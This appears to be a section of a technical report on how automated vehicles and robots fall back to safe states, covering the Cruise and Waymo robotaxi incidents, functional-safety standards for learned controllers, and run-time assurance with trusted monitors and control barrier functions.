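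Car makers' general arguments support both sides. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to absolute requirements, such as a ban on causing any collision, because they don't account for blocked sensors and other limits of real systems. It also wants requirements to be objective and measurable. "Outside an active travel lane" is much easier to measure than "reduces the risk of a crash", although someone would still have to decide when the surroundings prevent a better stop, for example whether an empty parking space 300 metres away counts as available.

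Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a car designed from the start to have no driver. Stopping in the lane is acceptable if the actuator's failure is classed as a vehicle failure, but not if it is classed as a driving system failure.

Smith's argument is stronger for classification and reporting, because a standard that every stopped car meets is no use for identifying badly designed cars. Regulators could close the reporting gap without changing the definition by requiring a report of every fallback that ends in a live lane, including its location and duration. The UN's drafting group has not settled the matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain gave the group a paper in September 2026 on open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including how to define it and what a vehicle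 must do after reaching it.

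## When the stop itself caused harm: robotaxi cases

In two incidents in San Francisco, robotaxis caused harm while following fallback rules designed to be safe. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over after a crash. In December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut, many of them waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go on.

### A crash, a stop and six more metres

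Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After the crash it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Neither report was as independent as a government investigation. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise.

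On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing the road ahead of them. The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −4.7 s | Having crossed the Cruise car's lane, she pauses in the Nissan's |
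| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car, at 31 km/h, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
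| 5.8 s | A fault check on the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 6 metres farther on |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. But it also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the car needed to brake. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the first collision should have been a warning, because it happened a few feet away and in view of the cameras. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards.

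### Why the car moved off again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated its severity and chose a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. Losing track of the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, because the software counted anything other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a possible person. But the system wrongly recorded a side collision, which led to an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre that takes the car out of traffic to a minimal risk condition. If it had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop.

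The system used its tracking data from the moment before the impact to work out where it had occurred. The woman was so low and close to the car that its lidars (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The data therefore placed her beside the car.

A second error, in the car's stored map, also led it to move again. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stay, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the position, and the car set off for another. Exponent calls the software's mistaken finding of a side collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It says the car would probably have stayed still if either the collision finding or the map had been correct.

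Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so duplicate brakes and steering would have made no difference, and calculating the rate of hardware failures would not have revealed the risk.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, making one wheel spin. The resulting mismatch between wheel-speed readings put the car into a "degraded state", in which it had to stop. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The software had detected a problem with the car's own driving but still had not recognised that anyone was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

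Cruise's design allowed the car to move when it had lost information about a person, whereas a well-designed stop button stops the machine when its signal is lost. Koopman proposes a safer default, in which a car does not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. He also suggests that the car wait briefly for remote staff. In this case, the contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over.

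Staying put also has risks, since another car may hit the stopped one or an ambulance may need the lane. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars stranded in traffic influenced the design. Pulling over at once may well be right after a minor scrape on a motorway, but at a city junction where the car has just hit what may be a pedestrian, waiting ten seconds would have done little harm.

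The European rules for automated cars do not clearly prevent this kind of accident. They require checks before a car leaves a minimal risk condition, but the Cruise car was still on its way to one when it first stopped, for a twentieth of a second. A rule about leaving a safe state needs to cover intermediate stops too.

### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the defect could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise wrote that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The filing describes the remedy only as an update to the collision-detection subsystem, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new version waits for clear evidence before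 pulling over or is better at recognising this type of impact.

Cruise estimated from driving records and simulations that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles when the crash happened, so road testing alone would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. At the estimated rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles would have between one and ten such collisions on average.

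California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed that the car moved again after first stopping. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. Cruise had stopped operating by then, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

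### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its driverless service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

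City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, or at least 53 hours in total (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If all the stoppages were at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five crossings of such signals. This ratio is rough because a car that waited half an hour and then drove on may be counted as both a stoppage and a crossing.

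People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes.

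### How one cautious stop becomes hundreds

A single car that pauses at a dark junction for 30 seconds does little harm, because other drivers go round it and a remote worker soon answers. Both depend on there being few other cars waiting.

Suppose five remote workers each answer two requests a minute from stopped cars, so they can handle ten. At eight requests a minute, the delays are short. If a power cut raises the rate to 15, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 40 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait 20 minutes. (These figures are illustrative. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car.) The queue stops growing only when most of the fleet is in it or the company stops sending cars out.

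The stopped cars also gather in the same places. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home. An ambulance can usually get past one stopped car, but five may block the road. If each of five cars near a junction had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being stuck at a given moment, the chance of all five being stuck together would be one in ten billion. If a single cause affects all five, that chance may be close to certain, much as one voltage surge can disable both channels of a safety circuit.

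A hazard analysis that considers one car at a time would rate the pause as safe and the remote worker as an extra safeguard. It would miss that every car in the city depends on the same small group of remote workers.

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo suspended the service that evening, but he said it should have done so as soon as its cars began having trouble. He asked what would have happened after an earthquake, when stopped robotaxis could block roads that rescuers need.

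Before Waymo had explained the event, Smith considered three possible causes: the cars lost their wireless connection, they rejected the advice they received, or Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account best fits the third. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may spend their time on a car that cannot move until the one in front has gone, so they need to consider how the cars in the fleet affect one another.

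Koopman is right that earlier suspension would have limited the damage. But the cars were designed to request confirmation, and Waymo has since changed that design. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said the company could now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark traffic signals would not need to request help. Waymo also told the city it had given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency.

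These changes should help in another power cut, but cars would go through some difficult crossings without a human check. The changes would help less if the mobile network failed too, because the notice has to reach the cars. A more general remedy would be to limit how long each car waits before it pulls over by itself, if it can do so safely. The company could also cap the number of cars on the road based on how many requests its staff can answer.

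### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after several failed to stop or slow down when they should have. On 5 November three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman who called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering work zones with people in them.

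The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo recalled its cars in June over that problem, after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. After the November order, the company stopped all freeway rides nationwide. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for their return.

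Waymo then issued two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The first concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such entries in Waymo's NHTSA filing and reports that the company had no final remedy in late November. The second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand.

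None of the incidents behind the ban or the recalls involved a car that stopped when it should have kept going. In the work zones, cars drove on where they should have stopped or turned away, and on Interstate 280 one failed to slow down with the traffic. In the hand-signal cases, the cars stopped correctly but left too soon, which is closer to what happened in the Cruise crash. Recognising hand signals also matters during power cuts, when police often direct traffic at dark junctions, because a car that crosses without asking remote staff has to recognise an officer's signals by itself.

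If a manufacturer responds to blocked streets by making its cars stop less readily, the cars may more often keep moving when they should be stopped. Tests of a new version need to count both unnecessary stops and failures to stop.

### What crash figures leave out

Waymo says that its driverless cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. These figures depend on which human drivers and roads the company uses for comparison. If they are even roughly right, the cars prevent many injuries in everyday driving, and a fleet that sometimes stops too readily may still be safer overall than the drivers it replaces.

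Injury counts can also vary with the definition used. Quinn Emanuel repeated Cruise's statement that the October 2023 crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or different cars.

A crash rate would count the Cruise accident once, whether the car stayed still or dragged the woman six metres. It would omit the 40-minute ambulance delay because nothing collided. It would also omit the three cars on Highway 101, which Waymo says hit nobody, although workers could have been in their path. An average over many millions of miles is also a poor guide to a rare day when hundreds of cars fail together.

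To judge how well the cars stop, regulators would need to know where each one stopped, for how long and what it blocked. In January 2026, Waymo declined to give California's utilities commission the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, Waymo still would not tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

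## Why learned controllers complicate the safety argument

In the Cruise crash, the car's hardware worked but its software misread an unusual situation. Learned controllers, which get their behaviour from training on data or in simulation, make such errors harder to rule out beforehand. How much this matters depends on whether the learned part chooses the machine's ordinary movements, detects that a stop is needed, or carries out the stop.

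### Planning, sensing and stopping

Suppose a learned program controls a robot arm that picks mixed parts out of a bin behind a light curtain. If the program swings the arm towards someone who has reached in, the curtain still signals a stop and the drives still remove the torque, because neither depends on the program. The installer only has to place the curtain far enough away for the arm to stop in time, even from the worst movement it could make.

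A camera and a neural network trained to recognise people could replace the light curtain. If the network misses someone, the safety controller receives no stop signal, so the machine keeps moving even if its brakes work perfectly. If people approach ten times an hour and the network misses one approach in 1,000, the safety function fails dangerously once every 100 hours on average. The limit for PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours.

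A robot arm does not need a learned controller to carry out the stop. A designer could train one to brake more smoothly, but a monitored drive would still cut the torque if the arm slowed less than expected.

Fail-safe design is harder for a humanoid robot. Its planner can make it walk too fast to stop without falling, so a separate limit on walking speed has to become a safety function. Its sensors have to measure the robot's own balance as well as detect where people are. If a learned program also keeps the robot upright during the stop, there is no simpler circuit to take over if that program fails.

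Until someone can quantify how often a balancing program fails, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* recommends limiting how often the robot has to make a safety stop and keeping its walking speed within what it can recover from. It also recommends treating any fault in the program as a fall and physically protecting people from that fall.

### What the usual argument needs

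A conventional safety argument starts with a written requirement and checks every later step against it. The requirement for a light curtain can be as exact as detecting any object at least 40 millimetres thick, but the requirement for a vehicle's camera might be to detect all pedestrians, which is much harder to define. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of a person in a wheelchair. In practice, the training data replace the specification. If no training image shows a worker kneeling behind a pallet, the gap may go unnoticed because no written requirement mentions kneeling.

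Reviewers can read ordinary code and trace each part to a requirement, but a network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, none of which corresponds to a requirement. An ordinary review therefore works for the software libraries that do the arithmetic but not for the trained model. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also nearly useless for a network that runs the same code on every image, because one photograph of an empty floor would give full coverage.

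Engineers know the main ways a contactor can fail and have data on how often it does. A neural network may fail because of a reflection, an unusual colour of overalls or a slightly tilted camera, and nobody can be sure that a list of such causes is complete. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, so engineers cannot rely on a network's confidence to detect its errors.

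Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a system's checks detect, means little without a list of failures. Engineers can estimate it for the computer by deliberately corrupting stored weights and counting how many of the resulting dangerous failures the checks detect. They cannot calculate it for errors that come from training because they do not know how many of those errors there are.

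Under IEC 61508, a complex device may not perform a safety function alone if less than 60 per cent of its failures are either safe or detected, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*. A designer could not apply an equivalent rule to training errors, because the share of those errors that are safe or detected is unknown.

Retraining a network can invalidate earlier safety evidence. In ordinary software with well-separated parts, changing the protection against one hazard should not affect the others, but retraining can change every weight. If a manufacturer adds pictures of wheelchairs to the training data, the network may become worse at recognising people who crouch, and engineers would have to repeat the old tests to find out. The third edition of IEC 61508-3 adds requirements for this kind of repeat testing, according to IEC (2026). Even an unchanged network can become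 less reliable if a new sensor or different lighting makes its inputs unlike the training data.

### Why PFH leaves these errors out

Training errors are systematic failures, so a hardware PFH does not include them. A network with fixed weights that misses a kneeling worker in one image will normally miss the worker every time it processes that image.

Sharif (2026), the founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, calls AI behaviour "inherently stochastic" in *Rethinking robotic safety*. This is true of models that pick their actions partly at random, but TR 5469 notes that many systems are deterministic once trained. Their errors seem random because engineers cannot predict which scenes will cause them.

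Duplicating the computer does not remove a training error. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with two parallel channels for perception, computing and control, and presents it as a path towards PL d with inexpensive hardware. Two channels can protect against a broken processor, but if both run the same network on similar images, they will tend to fail to detect the same person, and every other robot with that network will share the weakness.

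A pair of computers could therefore have a hardware PFH of 10⁻⁸ while the safety function failed every 100 hours, as in the camera example. TR 5469 suggests giving the channels separate training data, labelling rules, development teams and sensors. This should reduce shared errors, but there is no single accepted measure of how different two networks are.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

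A learned function can still have a statistical failure rate, because the situations that defeat it occur with some average frequency. Testers can estimate the rate by running the machine and counting dangerous failures. If the rate is constant at λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). For 95 per cent confidence, testers find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

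e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n hours without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the hourly failure rate is below 3/n. The table gives the hours needed to get below each level's upper limit, with the robots running day and night.

| Rate to show | Level | Hours without a failure | One robot | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour | SIL 1, PL b | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
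| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour | SIL 2, PL d | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | SIL 3, PL e | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from 30 million to about 47 million hours. If engineers retrained the network to correct the error, they would in principle have to start again.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that testers notice all of them, that the software stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use. Thirty million hours in car plants would be weak evidence for a bakery, where flour may settle on the camera and everyone wears white. According to TR 5469, test results cannot give a hard upper limit on the error rate, and even the confidence interval depends on the test data being similar enough to the data in service.

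A fleet of robots accumulates operating hours faster than a single robot. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications before a device counts as proven in use. She warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the data. A thousand robots collect only 730,000 hours in a month, so a company that retrained them monthly could never show a failure rate much below 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour from one version's record. While the hours accumulate, a manufacturer could protect people near the robots with a light curtain, run the network alongside it, and have a computer record what the network misses.

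Testers can also save time by making the robots stop more often. If a humanoid in service has to stop once an hour, it makes 30 million stops in 30 million hours. A hundred test robots, each stopping once a minute, could make that many in about seven months. These trials would cover failures during a stop, but not falls at other times. They would also need a realistic mix of floors, loads and positions in the stride.

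Simulation is faster still. A computer cluster running 10,000 simulated robots in real time would cover 30 million hours in about four months. The tests could include collisions too dangerous to stage with people, and testers would know the correct answer in every scene. But TR 5469 calls for evidence that the simulator matches physical tests closely enough for its purpose. If wet floors cause a fall once in a million real hours and the simulator leaves them out, the robot could complete the simulated hours without a fall even though its real rate is ten times the target.

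The technical report also suggests testing rare but serious events more often than they normally occur. Suppose only one situation is dangerous and it arises once in 1,000 hours. The network would then be allowed to fail in at most one in 10,000 of those situations, and 30,000 successful trials would show that it meets this limit. But testers would need to know that no other situation was dangerous, which requires a complete specification that they don't have.

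Earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed if it still applies. If a previous version ran for 20 million hours without a failure and engineers could show that the new one was at least as safe in every situation, another 10 million hours would be enough. An independent safeguard may help more. If a conventional scanner leaves people unprotected only once in 100,000 hours, the learned detector has to catch 99 per cent of those cases. About 300 successful trials would show this if they represented the cases the scanner misses.

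### What the standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, from 2010, lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Lundteigen explains that designers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it. The entry is also narrower than AI in general, because its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". IEC has put it under review.

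TR 5469 proposes a more detailed classification. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III had no known adequate methods in 2024. Deep-learning models are likely to be class II or III. The report also grades how the technology is used. Most of the examples in this table apply its definitions to the robots above.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
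|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system | A network that triggers a stop, or a program that balances a stopping humanoid |
| A2 | Works in such a system but cannot make automatic decisions | A diagnostic aid |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the system | A program that drafts safety rules |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner that changes how often an arm needs a protective stop |
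| D | Is outside the safety function and isolated from it | A planner that cannot affect the safety function |

In this scheme, class III technology can be used only at level D. A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project. Part 3 will give examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

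The next edition of IEC 61508 relies on that unfinished work. The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It leaves out class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3 mentions class III, so the two drafts do not quite match. The new edition is expected in early 2027, so manufacturers may receive it before all the requirements it refers to are ready.

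Road vehicles already have a separate specification for AI systems and models, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). Engineers use it together with ISO 26262 and, for systems with complex sensors, ISO 21448 (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). They derive the AI safety requirements from several sources, including weaknesses found in operation and a definition of the possible inputs (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). These requirements partly make up for the missing specification, but engineers still have to decide which inputs matter.

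UL 4600 takes another approach, based on a safety case. It specifies what developers of autonomous products should cover in their argument but largely leaves them to decide how to prove it. Its preface states that conformance does not guarantee a safe automated vehicle. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, lists the standard's third edition among its references. Developers can use UL 4600 to find a missing argument for a learned controller, but the standard does not supply the 30 million hours.

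### Self-evolving safety components in the EU

According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but its rules for the bodies that carry out third-party assessments have applied since 20 January 2024. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of higher-risk products that need such an assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not already been sold separately.

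Under this wording, a learned program that only plans an arm's movements would not need the outside assessment, but a learned camera system that triggers the protective stop might. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term may cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also the far more common models whose weights change only during training.

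The narrower reading would leave these categories nearly empty, at least for manufacturers who follow TR 5469, which allows continued learning only at level D, where the AI cannot affect a safety function. The wider reading would require outside assessment for most learned safety sensors. That seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since a frozen network can also contain undiscovered errors. But the word "evolving" fits a frozen network poorly, so manufacturers need an official answer on which reading applies.

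### Robots that follow instructions in words

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. It usually belongs in the planning role, but it makes the hazard analysis harder because the task is no longer fixed. An integrator can assess a cell where an arm moves boxes. But if someone can ask the same arm to pass a box cutter to a colleague, the tool, the path and the right way to stop all change.

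Fifty actions, 200 objects and 20 locations give 200,000 possible combinations, though some would make no sense. Testing each one once for a minute would take 139 days and would cover only one wording and one arrangement of each scene. A manufacturer could restrict the robot to an approved list, but that would remove much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

For robots that learn tasks from large general-purpose models, Sharif, whose company has an interest in the approach, recommends a "virtual cage", a safety boundary that software adjusts as people and the robot move. A predictable safety program would enforce the boundary even when the AI's perception failed. Such a boundary addresses collisions, but would not prevent a robot from handing someone a hot pan. It also needs sensors that locate people reliably, and using a learned detector for this would reintroduce the testing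 problem.

Huang and colleagues instead use a language model to translate written safety regulations into rules that a computer can check while the robot works. If the model does this only during development, engineers can review the rules before installing them, and the model is at usage level B. The engineers still have to notice any hazard that the regulations or the translation left out.

Research on such questions is less common than work on preventing collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to standards, cybersecurity and ethics.

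### Should safety functions exclude learning?

The argument for excluding AI from safety functions is that a simple safety function can be understood completely. The Analog Devices post quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare's distinction between a design so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies and one so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. The draft amendment for electric drives restricts AI in safety functions for similar reasons. Even TR 5469, which is meant to help people use AI, suggests redesigning the system to move the AI outside the safety function when engineers cannot establish reliable correct answers to test it against.

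This argument is convincing for stopping a fixed arm. Safe torque off and a brake already stop it, and a learned replacement would add uncertainty for little benefit.

Excluding learned perception has greater drawbacks. In the DGUV camera example, detecting a forearm and not just a whole arm shortened the separation distance by nearly half a metre, and a learned detector that did this reliably could shorten it by as much. One that distinguished people from passing pallets could also prevent needless stops, which give workers a reason to bypass a safeguard.

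In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, the writer imagines having to defend a decision not to use AI after an accident that AI would have prevented. IEC 61508-7 already provides some basis for using AI, in a remark that it can efficiently support supervision in diverse channels.

For a robot arm, one compromise is to let a learned detector trigger extra stops but never cancel a stop from the light curtain. The designer claims no risk reduction for the detector, so when it misses something, people are as well protected as they would be without it. A false alarm loses only a little production. For a walking humanoid, however, each extra stop could cause a fall, so false alarms can cause injuries.

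If a humanoid has to stay standing to be safe, its safety function must include balance. A hand-written balance controller would be easier to review than a learned one, but it would make people less safe if the robot fell more often with it. Both controllers would have to be tested with the same pushes, floors and stop commands to find out which is safer. A designer can avoid this choice by putting a trusted monitor and fallback around a learned controller, but only if the fallback can keep the robot standing or bring it down safely.

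## Keeping a learned controller under a trusted monitor

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor supervises an untrusted controller while the machine is working and can switch to a trusted fallback. The untrusted controller may be a neural network, a complicated program or a person. Developers do not have to prove that the controller never makes a dangerous move, as long as the monitor detects each one early enough for the fallback to bring the machine to a safe state.

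### From software upgrades to a diving F-16

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. Lui Sha, a co-author, generalized the idea in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

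On a delivery robot, the untrusted controller might be a neural network that steers along a busy pavement. The monitor checks the robot's speed, position and surroundings many times a second, and a switch determines whether the motors follow the network or the fallback. The fallback may do nothing except brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex does not require the fallback to be as capable as the controller it replaces.

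*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rescued an unconscious student pilot in an F-16 during a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the pilot was the untrusted controller, and the fallback was a single fixed manoeuvre.

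### How early the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits until the machine breaks a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine inside its recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can reach the safe state without passing through a dangerous one.

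At each check, the monitor predicts what state the machine would be in if the learned controller kept running until the next check and the fallback then took over. The prediction has to include the delays in sensing, deciding and switching. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the monitor passes the learned controller's command; otherwise, it switches to the fallback immediately. If the predictions are accurate, a machine that starts inside the set stays inside it, because every command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state.

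For a simple machine, engineers can work out a formula beforehand to test whether a state is recoverable. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill or, for a plane, a circle it can keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but that its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

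### A wheeled robot and a slippery floor

Suppose a robot is driving at 2 m/s towards an obstacle. Its monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the fallback needs 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s². It has to start the stop while the obstacle is still this far away:

2 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 metres

The 0.1 seconds matter because the obstacle may be just over 1.8 metres away at one check and just over 1.6 at the next. That leaves barely enough room to react and brake. At 1 m/s, the same formula gives only 0.65 metres, so a slow robot can work much closer to things.

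The braking rate depends on the grip between the wheels and the floor, which the monitor can only estimate. The table shows what happens if the monitor assumes 2 m/s² and acts at 1.8 metres but the floor allows a different rate.

| Real braking | Distance needed | Result of acting at 1.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m | Stops 20 cm short |
| 2 m/s² | 1.8 m | Stops just in time |
| 1.5 m/s² | 2.1 m | Hits the obstacle at 1.0 m/s |
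| 1 m/s² | 2.8 m | Hits the obstacle at 1.4 m/s |

A braking estimate that is one-third too high therefore leads to a collision at half the original speed. The robot may not discover the error until it brakes, when it is too late. A cautious designer would assume the most slippery floor on the site. If that floor allows braking at only 1 m/s² and the sensors reach only 1.8 metres, the robot should drive no faster than about 1.5 m/s.

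The calculation also assumes that the robot does not speed up before the fallback takes effect. If the learned controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during those 0.4 seconds, the distance rises from 1.8 to 2.3 metres. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they cover another 2.2 metres before the robot stops.

Large margins make the monitor intervene when nothing is wrong, and people may then switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The engineers had test pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

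### Adjusting commands instead of switching

A control barrier function lets a safety filter change a dangerous command only as much as necessary. The function, h, measures how much safety margin the machine has left, and h = 0 marks the boundary of the safe region. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to what the learned controller requested.

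For the wheeled robot, h can be the distance to the obstacle. With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 2 m/s from 2 metres away, 1 m/s from 1 metre and 0.5 m/s from half a metre. Without delays, this limit doesn't affect a robot driving at 2 m/s until the obstacle is 2 metres away. The robot then slows gradually and never reaches the obstacle.

Sometimes no command the machine can carry out satisfies the inequality. With α at 2 per second, the robot could keep driving at 2 m/s until it was 1 metre from the obstacle, but would then have to slow at 4 m/s², twice the maximum its brakes allow. Two limits can also conflict, for example if a robot has to stay a metre away from the shelves on both sides of an aisle 1.5 metres wide. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say the guarantee holds only if every state in the safe region has at least one permitted command.

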